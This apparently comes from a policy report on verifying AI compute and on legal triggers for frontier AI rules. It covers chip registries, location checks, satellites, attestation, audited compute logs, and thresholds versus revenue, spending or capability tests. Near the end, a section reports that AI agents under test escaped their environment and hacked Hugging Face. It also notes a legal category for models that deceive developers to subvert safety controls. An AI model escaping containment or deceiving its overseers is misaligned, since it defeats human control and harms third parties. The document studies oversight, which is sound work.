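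MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a far stricter rule, which is part of the international agreement the institute proposes. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, or two ordinary servers, and a coalition of states led by the United States and China would monitor what it runs. The exact limit is 15,840 TFLOP/s (trillion operations per second), which is 16 times the 990 TFLOP/s of one chip. Chips count as one cluster if any of the following is true:

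- They are in the same place.
- The connections between their servers add up to more than 25 Gbit/s.
- Their owner has networked them to perform workloads together.

A cluster at the limit, running at 40 per cent of its peak speed, performs about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, so it would need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the point at which MIRI's agreement prohibits training. The rule therefore leaves out clusters that cannot train a prohibited model on their own in any reasonable time.

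MIRI chose 25 Gbit/s because it is slower than the connections inside AI clusters but faster than almost any home or office internet connection, so ordinary people would not break the rule by accident. MIRI also assumed that nobody could train a large model over slower links, an assumption that low-communication training has since weakened. The agreement already prohibited such training, but an inspector who found one small cluster would have had trouble proving that it was part of a larger network.

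In April 2026, MIRI added a memory limit that would also require owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The speed limit alone doesn't restrict the size of the model a cluster can hold, because some chips have more memory for their speed than others. Training software typically needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the parameter itself, its gradient and several running averages. At that rate, 1,280 gigabytes is enough for a model with about 80 billion parameters, while the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needs five times as much.

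MIRI estimates that the new limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and would require five times as many small clusters. Investigators could look for the additional purchases, premises and people. The estimates come from a simulator that extends published experiments to runs much larger than anyone has tried, so the exact factors are uncertain. It still seems right that the limit would raise both the cost and the number of clusters, because each cluster could do a smaller share of the work.

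The rule would apply to much more than secret projects. A single server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips exceeds both limits, so every contributor to Covenant-72B would have had to register, as would many university departments. Two other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would require licenses starting at 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 100 and 1,000 H100s at peak speed. A legislature could adopt any of these limits quickly, since registration requires little more than a definition and a form, but the government would still need a way to find owners who don't register.

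### Location checks by signal delay

A registry entry can become wrong when somebody moves the chip. Officials could detect this by timing the chip's replies to a trusted server. The server sends a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives five milliseconds after the server sends the number, the chip is at most 750 kilometres from the server.

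A server in Singapore could confirm in this way that a chip registered in Malaysia had not moved to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, if the chip answered in less than 25 milliseconds, the minimum time for a signal to get there and back. An owner could make a chip look further away by delaying its answer, but not closer. Signals on real networks take longer than light travelling in a straight line, so officials would need several servers to avoid suspecting honest owners. The method also depends on the secret key staying inside the chip.

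The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, lists the location of compute among the things that can be verified now or soon. Governments could run the servers that check chips' locations themselves or leave this to chip makers. The Chip Security Act would require some form of this check for exported chips if Congress passed it. A successful check shows roughly where a chip is, but not who is using it or for what.

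### Satellites and power meters

Location checks cover only chips whose owners keep them connected and answering. To find the others, governments have to look for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how the visible signs change with the size of a site:

| Size of site | Power draw | Visible cooling equipment | What else looks like this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled machines | Few buildings of the same size |
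| 1,000 H100s | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled machines | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 H100s | About 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | A large share of commercial buildings |

Ten thousand H100s fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building is suspicious. A hundred H100s fit into a 12-metre shipping container and need no unusual cooling.

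The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin, because it comes from one open-source classifier of satellite images, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and owners may be able to hide larger ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

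Electricity records have a similar limit. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, unlike most commercial buildings, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some of which draw up to 500 megawatts. Smaller loads disappear among millions of business customers. Training BLOOM, a public research model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, less than many supermarkets use.

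Governments can use satellites without anyone's permission, while aircraft need access to the airspace and power monitoring needs the help of electricity companies. All three methods are available today for large sites. But MIRI's registration limit is about 600 times smaller than the smallest sites satellites can reliably find. To enforce such a rule at sites below 10 megawatts, officials would have to rely mainly on sales records and information from people.

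### Proof from the chips themselves

In hardware attestation, a protected part of a computer records which software the computer has loaded and signs the record with a secret key so that an outsider can check it. Companies already sell versions of this. In August 2026, OPAQUE (2026), a company that protects data during processing, announced TRACE, an open standard developed with AMD, Intel and others. TRACE would provide signed evidence of which software ran, which policies applied and what kinds of data the software handled.

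A bank could use this evidence to prove to its customers that it ran an approved model. An official needs more than this, because an owner who wants to hide a computation can run it on a machine that doesn't report. Attestation therefore shows that a whole fleet followed the rules only if the official has a complete list of the chips and every chip reports.

Chips could also count their own operations. This would correct the fourfold error in the earlier reinforcement learning example, in which an official had to guess how busy the chips were. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three designs:

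| Design | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use the counters already built into chips such as the H100 | Cheapest, since it needs no new chip | Nvidia designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering |
| Spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which checks a licence and an allowance of computation | No single point of failure, and less than 1 per cent of an H100's area | Every block is physically exposed |
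| Put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that enters and leaves the chip | Easier to protect | One point of failure, and an unknown loss of speed |

The paper suggests using the existing counters for domestic rules, where cloud providers cooperate, and the sealed processor for treaties. It argues that hardware for a treaty has to reveal tampering but doesn't have to be unbreakable. Nuclear inspectors use seals in the same way, because they will notice if a country breaks one.

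None of the new designs is close to use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years until enough chips have the feature. If chip makers started in January 2027, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. By then, if efficiency improves as fast as most researchers estimate, the hardware needed to match a run that takes 10^26 FLOP today could fit in a server room. The paper finds that the methods most important for treaties are generally the least mature.

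David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, expects that a treaty to pause training today would mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would allow the data centres to reopen. David claims no expertise, but Barnett also describes powering chips off as the last resort when states don't trust the monitoring. Shutting down is expensive because the owners also lose their income from inference. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, urge the United States to speed up work on verification that rival states could trust. That seems worthwhile even for a government that doesn't want a pause, because the tools take so long to develop.

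### Inspectors and whistleblowers

People can find out things that no sensor measures, such as who ordered a job and why. Seven of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include on-site inspectors, six include challenge inspections, and five protect whistleblowers. One party to an agreement can demand a challenge inspection when it suspects another of breaking it. Under MIRI's agreement, the United States and China could also order inspections at random.

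MIRI thinks whistleblowers would make a large secret network almost impossible to hide. Such a network would need tens of thousands of small clusters, and technicians would have to visit each one. Suppose 1,000 workers know what they are part of, and each has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of reporting the project in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is then 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99 per cent. But a technician who installs two servers in an office may not suspect anything. Researchers and managers know more, but there are fewer of them.

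Whistleblower schemes are cheap and need no new technology. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that protections for AI staff could win large majorities in the Congress elected in November 2026. He thinks stronger action against chip smuggling probably has support in both parties, but expects the president could veto anything more ambitious.

Companies have begun to give outsiders access voluntarily. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, interviewed Anthropic staff and analysed about 11 weeks of the company's internal data in autumn 2026. METR was measuring how fast Anthropic's models were improving, not auditing its chips, but the review shows that a leading developer can give an outside group detailed access. Anthropic redacted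 parts of the report, which limited how precisely METR could publish its estimates. A regulator would have to decide in advance what a company may redact.

### Accounting for a company's whole fleet

For the largest developers, officials could replace the count for each model with an account of the whole fleet. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every GPU-hour it uses (one hour on one AI chip), publish how it divides them among different purposes, and let an independent auditor check the result. The process has four steps:

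1. The company logs each workload with its GPU-hours, user, type of chip and time. For inference, it also records the model, the number of tokens and, if customers' answers are involved, whether they later feed into training.
2. AI systems and staff label each workload according to whether it helps to make models more capable. They convert different chips into a common unit and estimate how much of the fleet was idle.
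3. The company publishes the totals, for example every two weeks, with its method, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve.
4. An outside auditor verifies the published figures.

Dean and Larsen give an example of a disclosure before and after "pacing", their term for a company slowing its development of new abilities.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
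|---|---|---|
| Making models more capable | 66 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Serving customers | 19 per cent | 51 per cent |
| Checking for misuse | 4 per cent | 11 per cent |
| Other research, such as safety | 4 per cent | 11 per cent |
| Idle | 7 per cent | 7 per cent |

The numbers are invented, but the categories solve several of the counting problems described earlier. Although generating attempts during reinforcement learning is inference on the chips, in the log it falls under making models more capable. So does the inference an unreleased model uses to write code for its successor. Nobody has to decide which model this work belongs to, because the account covers the whole company.

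Dean and Larsen admit that they have no precise definition of work that makes models more capable. Some safety research also improves a model's abilities, and they would count it as capabilities research.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) separates two questions for the auditor: whether the compute the auditor can see matches the published division, and whether the company uses any compute the auditor can't see. To answer the second, the auditor needs an independent count of the chips. Suppose a registry lists 100,000 chips for a company. In two weeks they could supply 33.6 million GPU-hours. If the log contains 30 million and 7 per cent of the fleet was idle, about 1.2 million GPU-hours are missing, equal to about 3,700 chips running for the full two weeks. The speed test for a 10^26 rule would flag a customer at 2,700 chips, so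 the auditor should ask where the missing chips are.

To check the division, Dean and Larsen would have each report describe a random sample of, for example, 30 projects that the company labelled as not improving capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 10 per cent of the compute under that label is mislabelled, the sample has a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one mislabelled project. If 2 per cent is mislabelled, the chance is 45 per cent for one report and about 91 per cent over four. The auditor still has to recognise from the description that the project is mislabelled.

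Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version is strong enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a reason to mislead the auditor. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under strong pressure. That figure is their own estimate for a proposed system, and is best treated as a target until auditors have tried the method on a real fleet.

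An error of 6 per cent is small compared with the difference between 66 and 20 per cent in the illustration, so an official could rely on such an audit to judge a company's overall direction, including whether it had really slowed down. The audit could not prove that the company had trained no undeclared model, because the error is large compared with a single training run. If the error is a share of the whole fleet, 6 per cent of OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents is about 104,000 chips, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in 28 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

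The proposal also has a political aim. An earlier plan, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, called for requirements on how companies divide their compute. In the newer version on the project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year, though they are "not very confident in any given detail". Companies that agreed on such a cap among themselves could face problems under competition law. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, authorities could treat the cap as an agreement between competitors to restrict output. Publishing audited figures doesn't require a cap, so a government that rejects pacing could still adopt the log.

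Companies could start soon with the records they already keep. Dean and Larsen propose first including the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California requires, and later moving them to a channel where false statements carry serious liability, such as financial reports.

### What hardware accounting can't cover

Most of the methods apply only to specialised AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors from their analysis. Manufacturers sell tens of millions of graphics cards a year, mostly for games, so a registry of them would cover much of the public's computers. The methods can also miss small specialised models. According to the 2024 proposal for a registry, some dangerous biological tools need little compute and require other policies.

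Registries raise fewer privacy problems than logs, because a registry of large clusters contains mostly company names, while a company-wide log can include transcripts of customers' conversations. Auditors should therefore open individual records only when they have a reason. Rivals would also learn from the published totals where a company is investing. A government that can see or switch off every chip could use this power against its opponents.

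Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring to remain technically possible for small clusters if every chip is known, but it becomes more expensive as the limits fall and there are more owners to inspect. Auditing a few large developers is affordable by comparison, and the companies could pay for it.

International rules also need the cooperation of states. Barnett notes that governments may keep AI chips in secret military data centres and refuse to show them to rivals. Some may stockpile chips before an expected ban. Smuggled chips leave no formal record, and countries outside the agreement could host them. Even an honest government must convince others that it has hidden nothing. A domestic disclosure law avoids most of these problems, but it covers only companies that the country's courts can reach.

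### Which methods still work

The ratings in the table assume that governments have adopted each method. "Spread-out training" includes both company-owned sites and runs over the internet.

| Method | Spread-out training | Rising efficiency | More post-training | More inference | Ready in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Yes, because a split run still needs chips | Weaker, because fewer missing chips are enough | Yes, but shows capacity only | Yes, but shows capacity only | Feasible for new chips; large gaps for old ones |
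| Cluster registration with a memory limit | Partly, since it makes small clusters less useful | Weaker, because the limit has to fall | Yes, for registered clusters | Partly, since a few chips can run a finished model | As a legal duty, yes; enforcement is weak |
| Location checks | Yes, for chips that respond | Yes, for chips that respond | No information about use | No information about use | Nearly |
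| Satellites and power records | Only for large sites | No, once small sites are enough | No information about use | No information about use | Yes, above about 10 megawatts |
| Attestation and metering | Yes, if every chip reports | Yes, if every chip reports | Yes | Yes | Commercial versions only |
| Inspections and whistleblowers | Partly, since small sites attract less notice | Weaker, because projects need fewer people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
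| Company-wide log | Yes, for all of the company's declared chips | Misses new small developers | Yes | Yes, including internal use | Could start soon; the audit is untested |

Rising efficiency weakens most of these methods because it lets owners with fewer chips train the same models. The company-wide log works best for post-training and inference, but it needs a chip registry to show that it is complete. Governments could start with the few developers that own or rent the largest fleets, whose chips are easiest to count, while manufacturers begin recording new chips sold to everyone else.

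## Rewriting the legal trigger and keeping it current

Before a government can require audited compute logs, it has to define which companies must keep them. The laws now in force do this mainly by setting a threshold on the compute used to train a single model. If that threshold no longer covers the right models, legislators have several options, each of which misses a different kind of developer. They can lower it, combine it with a revenue minimum, replace it with a test of the developer's size or the model's abilities, or let an agency name the models.

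### Compute as a first filter

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against fixed thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a threshold set today will soon cover the wrong models. One of her examples is Cohere's Aya 23, which outperformed BLOOM with less than a twentieth of the parameters. She also points out that developers improve models with better data, fine-tuning and tools, which add little compute. DeepSeek later built R1 from a model below every threshold now in force, which supports her argument.

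If governments use compute thresholds, Hooker wants them to change as the field does, for example by covering a fixed percentage of each year's models, and to include other measures of risk. A percentage would keep the number of covered models manageable, but it would still pick out the models trained with the most compute, so an efficient model with leading abilities could go uncovered. The regulator would also need compute totals for the models below the cut-off to know where the cut-off lies.

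*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is a crude measure of risk but the best first filter available, because developers can estimate it before training and measure it cheaply. The paper says a threshold should only select models for a closer look, and evaluations should then determine what the developer has to do.

Hooker's objections mostly apply to thresholds that decide how dangerous a model is, which Heim and Koessler don't propose. But their argument for using thresholds as a filter makes the 10^26 FLOP figure in the American laws hard to justify. Letting a dangerous model go unexamined is worse than requiring a report or a round of tests for a harmless one, so a legislature that uses a threshold as a filter should set it low and attach light duties to it.

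### A lower number or a revenue test

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP is the simplest change. It would cover more of the leading labs' models and leave a margin for extra inference, but it would still miss most distilled models, and governments would need to lower the threshold again as methods improve.

Legislators have answered the usual objection, the burden on small companies, with a revenue test. In July 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an amendment to SB 53 that added annual revenue of $100 million to the definition of a "large developer", to spare smaller start-ups. According to a later analysis by the committee, legislators made further changes to satisfy opponents. They raised the figure to $500 million, dropped independent audits, excluded models below the compute threshold, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust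 the definition by regulation.

Revenue is easy to check, but it measures sales rather than technical ability. A lab with rich investors can spend billions on a model before it sells anything. The test also lags, because California counts revenue from the preceding calendar year. A company whose sales pass $500 million in March 2027 becomes a large developer in January 2028.

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, used the cost of training instead. It would have covered a fine-tuned model only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and exceeded a compute threshold, initially 3 × 10^25 operations according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. The bill would have let a state agency set the compute threshold from 2027 and would have adjusted the dollar threshold for inflation every year (Emerging Technology Observatory, *Safe and Secure Innovation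 for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*).

Adjusting the cost threshold for inflation is wrong because compute gets cheaper. At $2 per H100-hour and 40 per cent of peak speed, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million, so the compute threshold would have been stricter than the $10 million cost threshold at first. If the same money buys twice as much compute every two years, the cost of those operations falls to $10 million in about four years. After that, the cost threshold would exclude larger and larger runs, while better methods made each run more dangerous.

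### The size of the developer

An entity-based trigger applies to a developer because of its size or spending, regardless of how much compute any one model uses. The law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan and Dean Ball, who wrote the Hyperdimensional article on decentralised training, argued for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that many of the risks come from how a company works. For example, thieves may steal a model's parameters, or staff may rely on an unreleased model to do research. A law about single models is poorly suited to such risks, and its compute threshold needs revising whenever training methods change. They would instead use a measure such as annual spending on AI research and development, which a company can't reduce simply by training one model more efficiently.

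Such a trigger would also cover the compute used for experiments and unreleased models, which makes up most of the research compute at companies such as OpenAI but is mostly not counted in any released model's total.

A trigger based on AI research spending misses small firms with dangerous models, and a regulator may be unable to check the accounts of foreign companies. It can also cover large firms that train no models of concern to a regulator, such as a car maker that spends $1.5 billion a year on driving software. Companies and officials would also have to agree on what counts as AI research, although companies already make similar judgements for tax and accounting.

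A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists six measures of a developer's scale:

- a valuation above $10 billion, if AI makes up a substantial part of the business
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI
- training above 10^26 FLOP, or a figure that a new commission would set
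- more than 500 employees working on AI

The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) describes the commission as an independent state body with authority over companies that do substantial AI research in California. Capital raised is a useful addition to the usual list because it would reveal a well-funded lab with no sales. Valuation is a poor addition because a fall in share prices could release a company from its duties even though its models had not changed.

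California still has time to settle such questions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape the state's approach for years.

### Tested capability

A legislature could also make the duties depend on what a model can do in tests. This trigger comes closest to the purpose of the laws, and it would cover an efficient or distilled model that falls below any compute or spending threshold.

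After the veto of SB 1047, California's own experts wrote a report that leaned toward triggers based on what a model can do. Jackson (2025) describes the report in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*. According to a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a small model that helps design malware would trigger scrutiny, while a larger one for business analytics might not. The July 2025 amendments to SB 53 used a weaker form of this idea. Developers would choose their own capability thresholds and disclose when a model exceeded them, so a company that cautiously set low thresholds would have more to disclose than one that set them high.

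A regulator can't test a model it doesn't know about or one that doesn't exist yet. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that evaluators may miss new abilities in models trained at a larger scale. Test results also depend on how much inference the testers allow, so the law would have to specify the amount.

Testing works better as a second step, after something else has selected the models. For models that anyone can download, the selection could be very broad because the computation is cheap. In the earlier example, an ordinary answer from a model trained with 10^24 FLOP cost about a tenth of a cent. An agency could put 500 questions to each of 1,000 such models, using 100 times the normal inference compute per answer, for about $50,000. Staff and specialised tests would cost more than the computation. Officials could use this to find dangerous small models after release,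 but it wouldn't help with models that a company keeps private.

### Designation by an agency

A legislature can give an agency the power to add models or change the compute threshold, rather than write a complete definition into law. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission both powers. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers the legislature has given it. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and can extend that period by another three.

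The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy and number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU's market if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. A developer can ask for a reassessment six months after the decision.

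In principle, designation can cover nearly every kind of model the compute threshold misses, including distilled models. But the Commission needs evidence about models whose developers had no duty to notify it. Each decision also takes staff time and may end up in court, so designation works better for a few important exceptions than for hundreds of similar models.

The United States has gone further in leaving the choice to an official. According to Mondaq, President Trump's executive order on frontier models lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are covered. The NSA employs people who can judge whether a model is useful for cyberattacks, and its director can respond to a new model without waiting for Congress. But developers can't calculate in advance whether the director will cover a model, as they could with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The scheme is also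 voluntary, so a developer can refuse to cooperate even if its model is covered.

### California after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not require a report. The state said the attack did not meet the law's "reporting threshold", according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

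The published evidence points to the law's definition of a reportable incident, though that phrase makes it easy to blame the 10^26 FLOP figure. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the law requires reports only for incidents involving deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk means, for instance, 50 or more deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The National Law Review mentions another category, a frontier model that deceives its own developer to subvert safety controls. Agents escaping from a test arguably belong in that category, but the state evidently disagreed.

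Lowering the compute threshold would therefore not have brought this attack within the law, but it could matter for a future attack, because SB 53 covers incidents with frontier models, which it defines by compute. If California required reports of every escape but kept the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, an identical attack by a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP would still not have to be reported. The state needs to widen the definition of an incident first and then check which models the law covers.

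After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations with help from four experts, and he published the result on 18 November. His announcement, reprinted by Random Lengths News, calls for standards set by the state, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and the power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. It also proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input.

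The announcement does not include a new compute threshold, but two other recommendations, listed in Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), would do more to help officials see what a company is doing. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. That disclosure would cover much of the internal inference that is not counted in any model's training total. It would also require a definition of "automating AI development", which would raise the same disputes over mixed uses as company-wide logs.

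From 7 December, legislators could introduce bills based on these recommendations. Xavier Becerra, who won the election for governor in November, will have to sign or veto any that pass.

### Anthropic's proposal and its critics

Anthropic has proposed combining several of these triggers. Its "Advanced AI Framework" of June 2026 would cover a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The draft federal bill that followed sets the compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The framework's spending test makes it stronger than California's revenue test, because it would also cover a lab that spends heavily on research but has no revenue.

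David Sacks attacked the draft for covering too many companies, while safety advocates said it requires too little of those it covers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) writes that the draft reads as if Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns. He considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it could make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are now.

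According to Baker Botts, the draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of death or serious injury to over 50 people or of damage above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

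Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* contrasts this with Anthropic's statement in June that states should keep their full authority unless there is a strong federal law. It also reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI was less critical, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading labs had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic defends the bill on the grounds that it would make testing, publication and independent evaluation legal duties. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, after the criticism, the company said it would revise the bill.

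The charge of self-interest is more convincing for the override of state laws than for the trigger. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover more of Anthropic's own models, and the size condition exempts the small rivals that a self-serving bill would be expected to burden. But replacing several strict state laws with one weaker federal law would benefit every large developer. Congress could adopt the trigger without the override. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it replaces only less strict state laws and adds disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement.

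### Four triggers applied to five developers

The companies in the table are invented. The research trigger applies above $1 billion a year, the figure in Anthropic's framework, but here it has no compute condition.

| Developer | Largest model | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI research | Above 10^26? | Above 10^25? | Above 10^25, with $500 million in revenue? | Research above $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
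| Market leader | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | $20 billion | $15 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Efficient leading lab | 8 × 10^25 FLOP | $5 billion | $4 billion | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lab without a product | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | None | $2 billion | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Start-up with an average model | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | $40 million | $100 million | No | Yes | No | No |
| Small firm that distils | 10^24 FLOP | $5 million | $8 million | No | No | No | No |

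Suppose that thorough tests would find a dangerous ability in every model except the start-up's. The current US threshold would then cover one of the four dangerous models. It would miss the efficient lab's model, which may be as capable as the market leader's. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover three of the dangerous models, along with the start-up's harmless one. Adding the revenue condition would exempt the start-up, but it would also exempt the lab without a product, whose model is dangerous.

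A trigger based on research spending does best here, covering three dangerous models with no false alarms, but only because the table has no car maker, which it would wrongly cover. Requiring a model above 10^25 FLOP and either $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in research spending gives the same result and excludes the car maker.

If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the efficient lab could train an equally capable model with about 9 × 10^24 FLOP after two years. Neither of the triggers that use 10^25 would cover that model, nor would the combined trigger unless somebody lowered the compute figure. The research trigger would still cover the company.

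None of the four covers the small firm. At $2 per chip-hour, training its model costs about $1.4 million. Even the distillation rule in the first version of New York's RAISE Act would have missed it, since that rule started at $5 million. A spending threshold low enough to include this firm would include thousands of others, so officials have to find its model by testing published models, or hear about it from the company that owns the teacher model. They also need a power of designation to act on what they find.

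A reasonable law would therefore use the combined trigger to decide which companies must report in advance, and let an agency designate other models after testing them. A small firm that never publishes its model could still escape both rules.

### A procedure for reviewing the threshold

California's law already directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, taking account of technical developments and international standards, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). The review includes the definitions of a frontier model and of both types of developer, as Mondaq's *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* notes. But the department can only make recommendations to the legislature, which may ignore them or take a year to act. The 2025 expert report suggested revisiting thresholds yearly or whenever a major advance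 occurs, which is a better schedule if somebody defines a major advance beforehand.

A workable procedure could have four steps:

1. Every January, covered developers give the agency their compute totals by stage, their spending, and the results of a fixed set of tests, in confidence where necessary.
2. The agency adds its own tests of models outside the law and publishes a short list of indicators.
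3. If an indicator reaches a level fixed in advance, the agency proposes a change, takes comments for 60 days and decides. It may move the compute threshold by up to a factor of ten in either direction from the figure that the legislature last approved. Larger changes need a vote.
4. A serious incident with a model outside the law starts the same process at once.

The factor of ten lets the agency respond faster than a legislature could, but prevents it from extending the law to every university or effectively repealing it. A regulator should test the suggested levels in this table on past data before adopting them.

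| Indicator | Reading that prompts a change | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Least training compute that reaches a reference ability | Below the threshold | Lower the threshold below that amount |
| The ten most capable models in standard tests | At least one is below the threshold | Lower the threshold, or add a size trigger |
| Tests of models outside the law at 100 times normal inference | A model shows a dangerous ability | Designate it; lower the threshold if this keeps happening |
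| Compute that the legal definition leaves out | More than a tenth of the declared total | Rewrite the counting rule |
| Compute spent on automating AI research | Doubles within a year at a covered developer | Extend testing duties to internal use |
| Covered models far below the reference ability | More than half, two years in a row | Raise the threshold or tighten the size condition |

Companies have suggested other indicators. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems perform themselves, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their compute. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its pre-trained models improved over time and proposed it as a measure of the pace of development. Perplexity could give early warning of better training methods,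 because it changes gradually and developers already measure it during pre-training. But it shows nothing about later reinforcement learning, and companies' figures are comparable only if they use the same test text.

A regulator should be wary of relying only on figures that companies choose and calculate themselves. Outside auditors help, but they may depend on the companies for work. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", according to Jefferson Public Radio. Under the November recommendations, the state would consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, which would reduce this pressure. The same auditors could collect the data for the yearly review.

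If McCandlish's statement is right and one of the Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP is among the ten most capable models, the second indicator has already reached the level set for it in the three American states. The agency could lower the threshold to 10^25 without a new vote, but no further.

A legislature that starts at 10^25 FLOP would give the agency more time. If efficiency tripled each year, the agency would need a new vote at its third yearly review, when the matching threshold would be about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, it would need a new vote at the second review. On its own, a threshold that low would be unmanageable, because thousands of developers could exceed it. Combined with the size condition, it would still apply in advance only to companies with large revenues or research budgets, and the agency could keep lowering it without adding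 small firms to the list.
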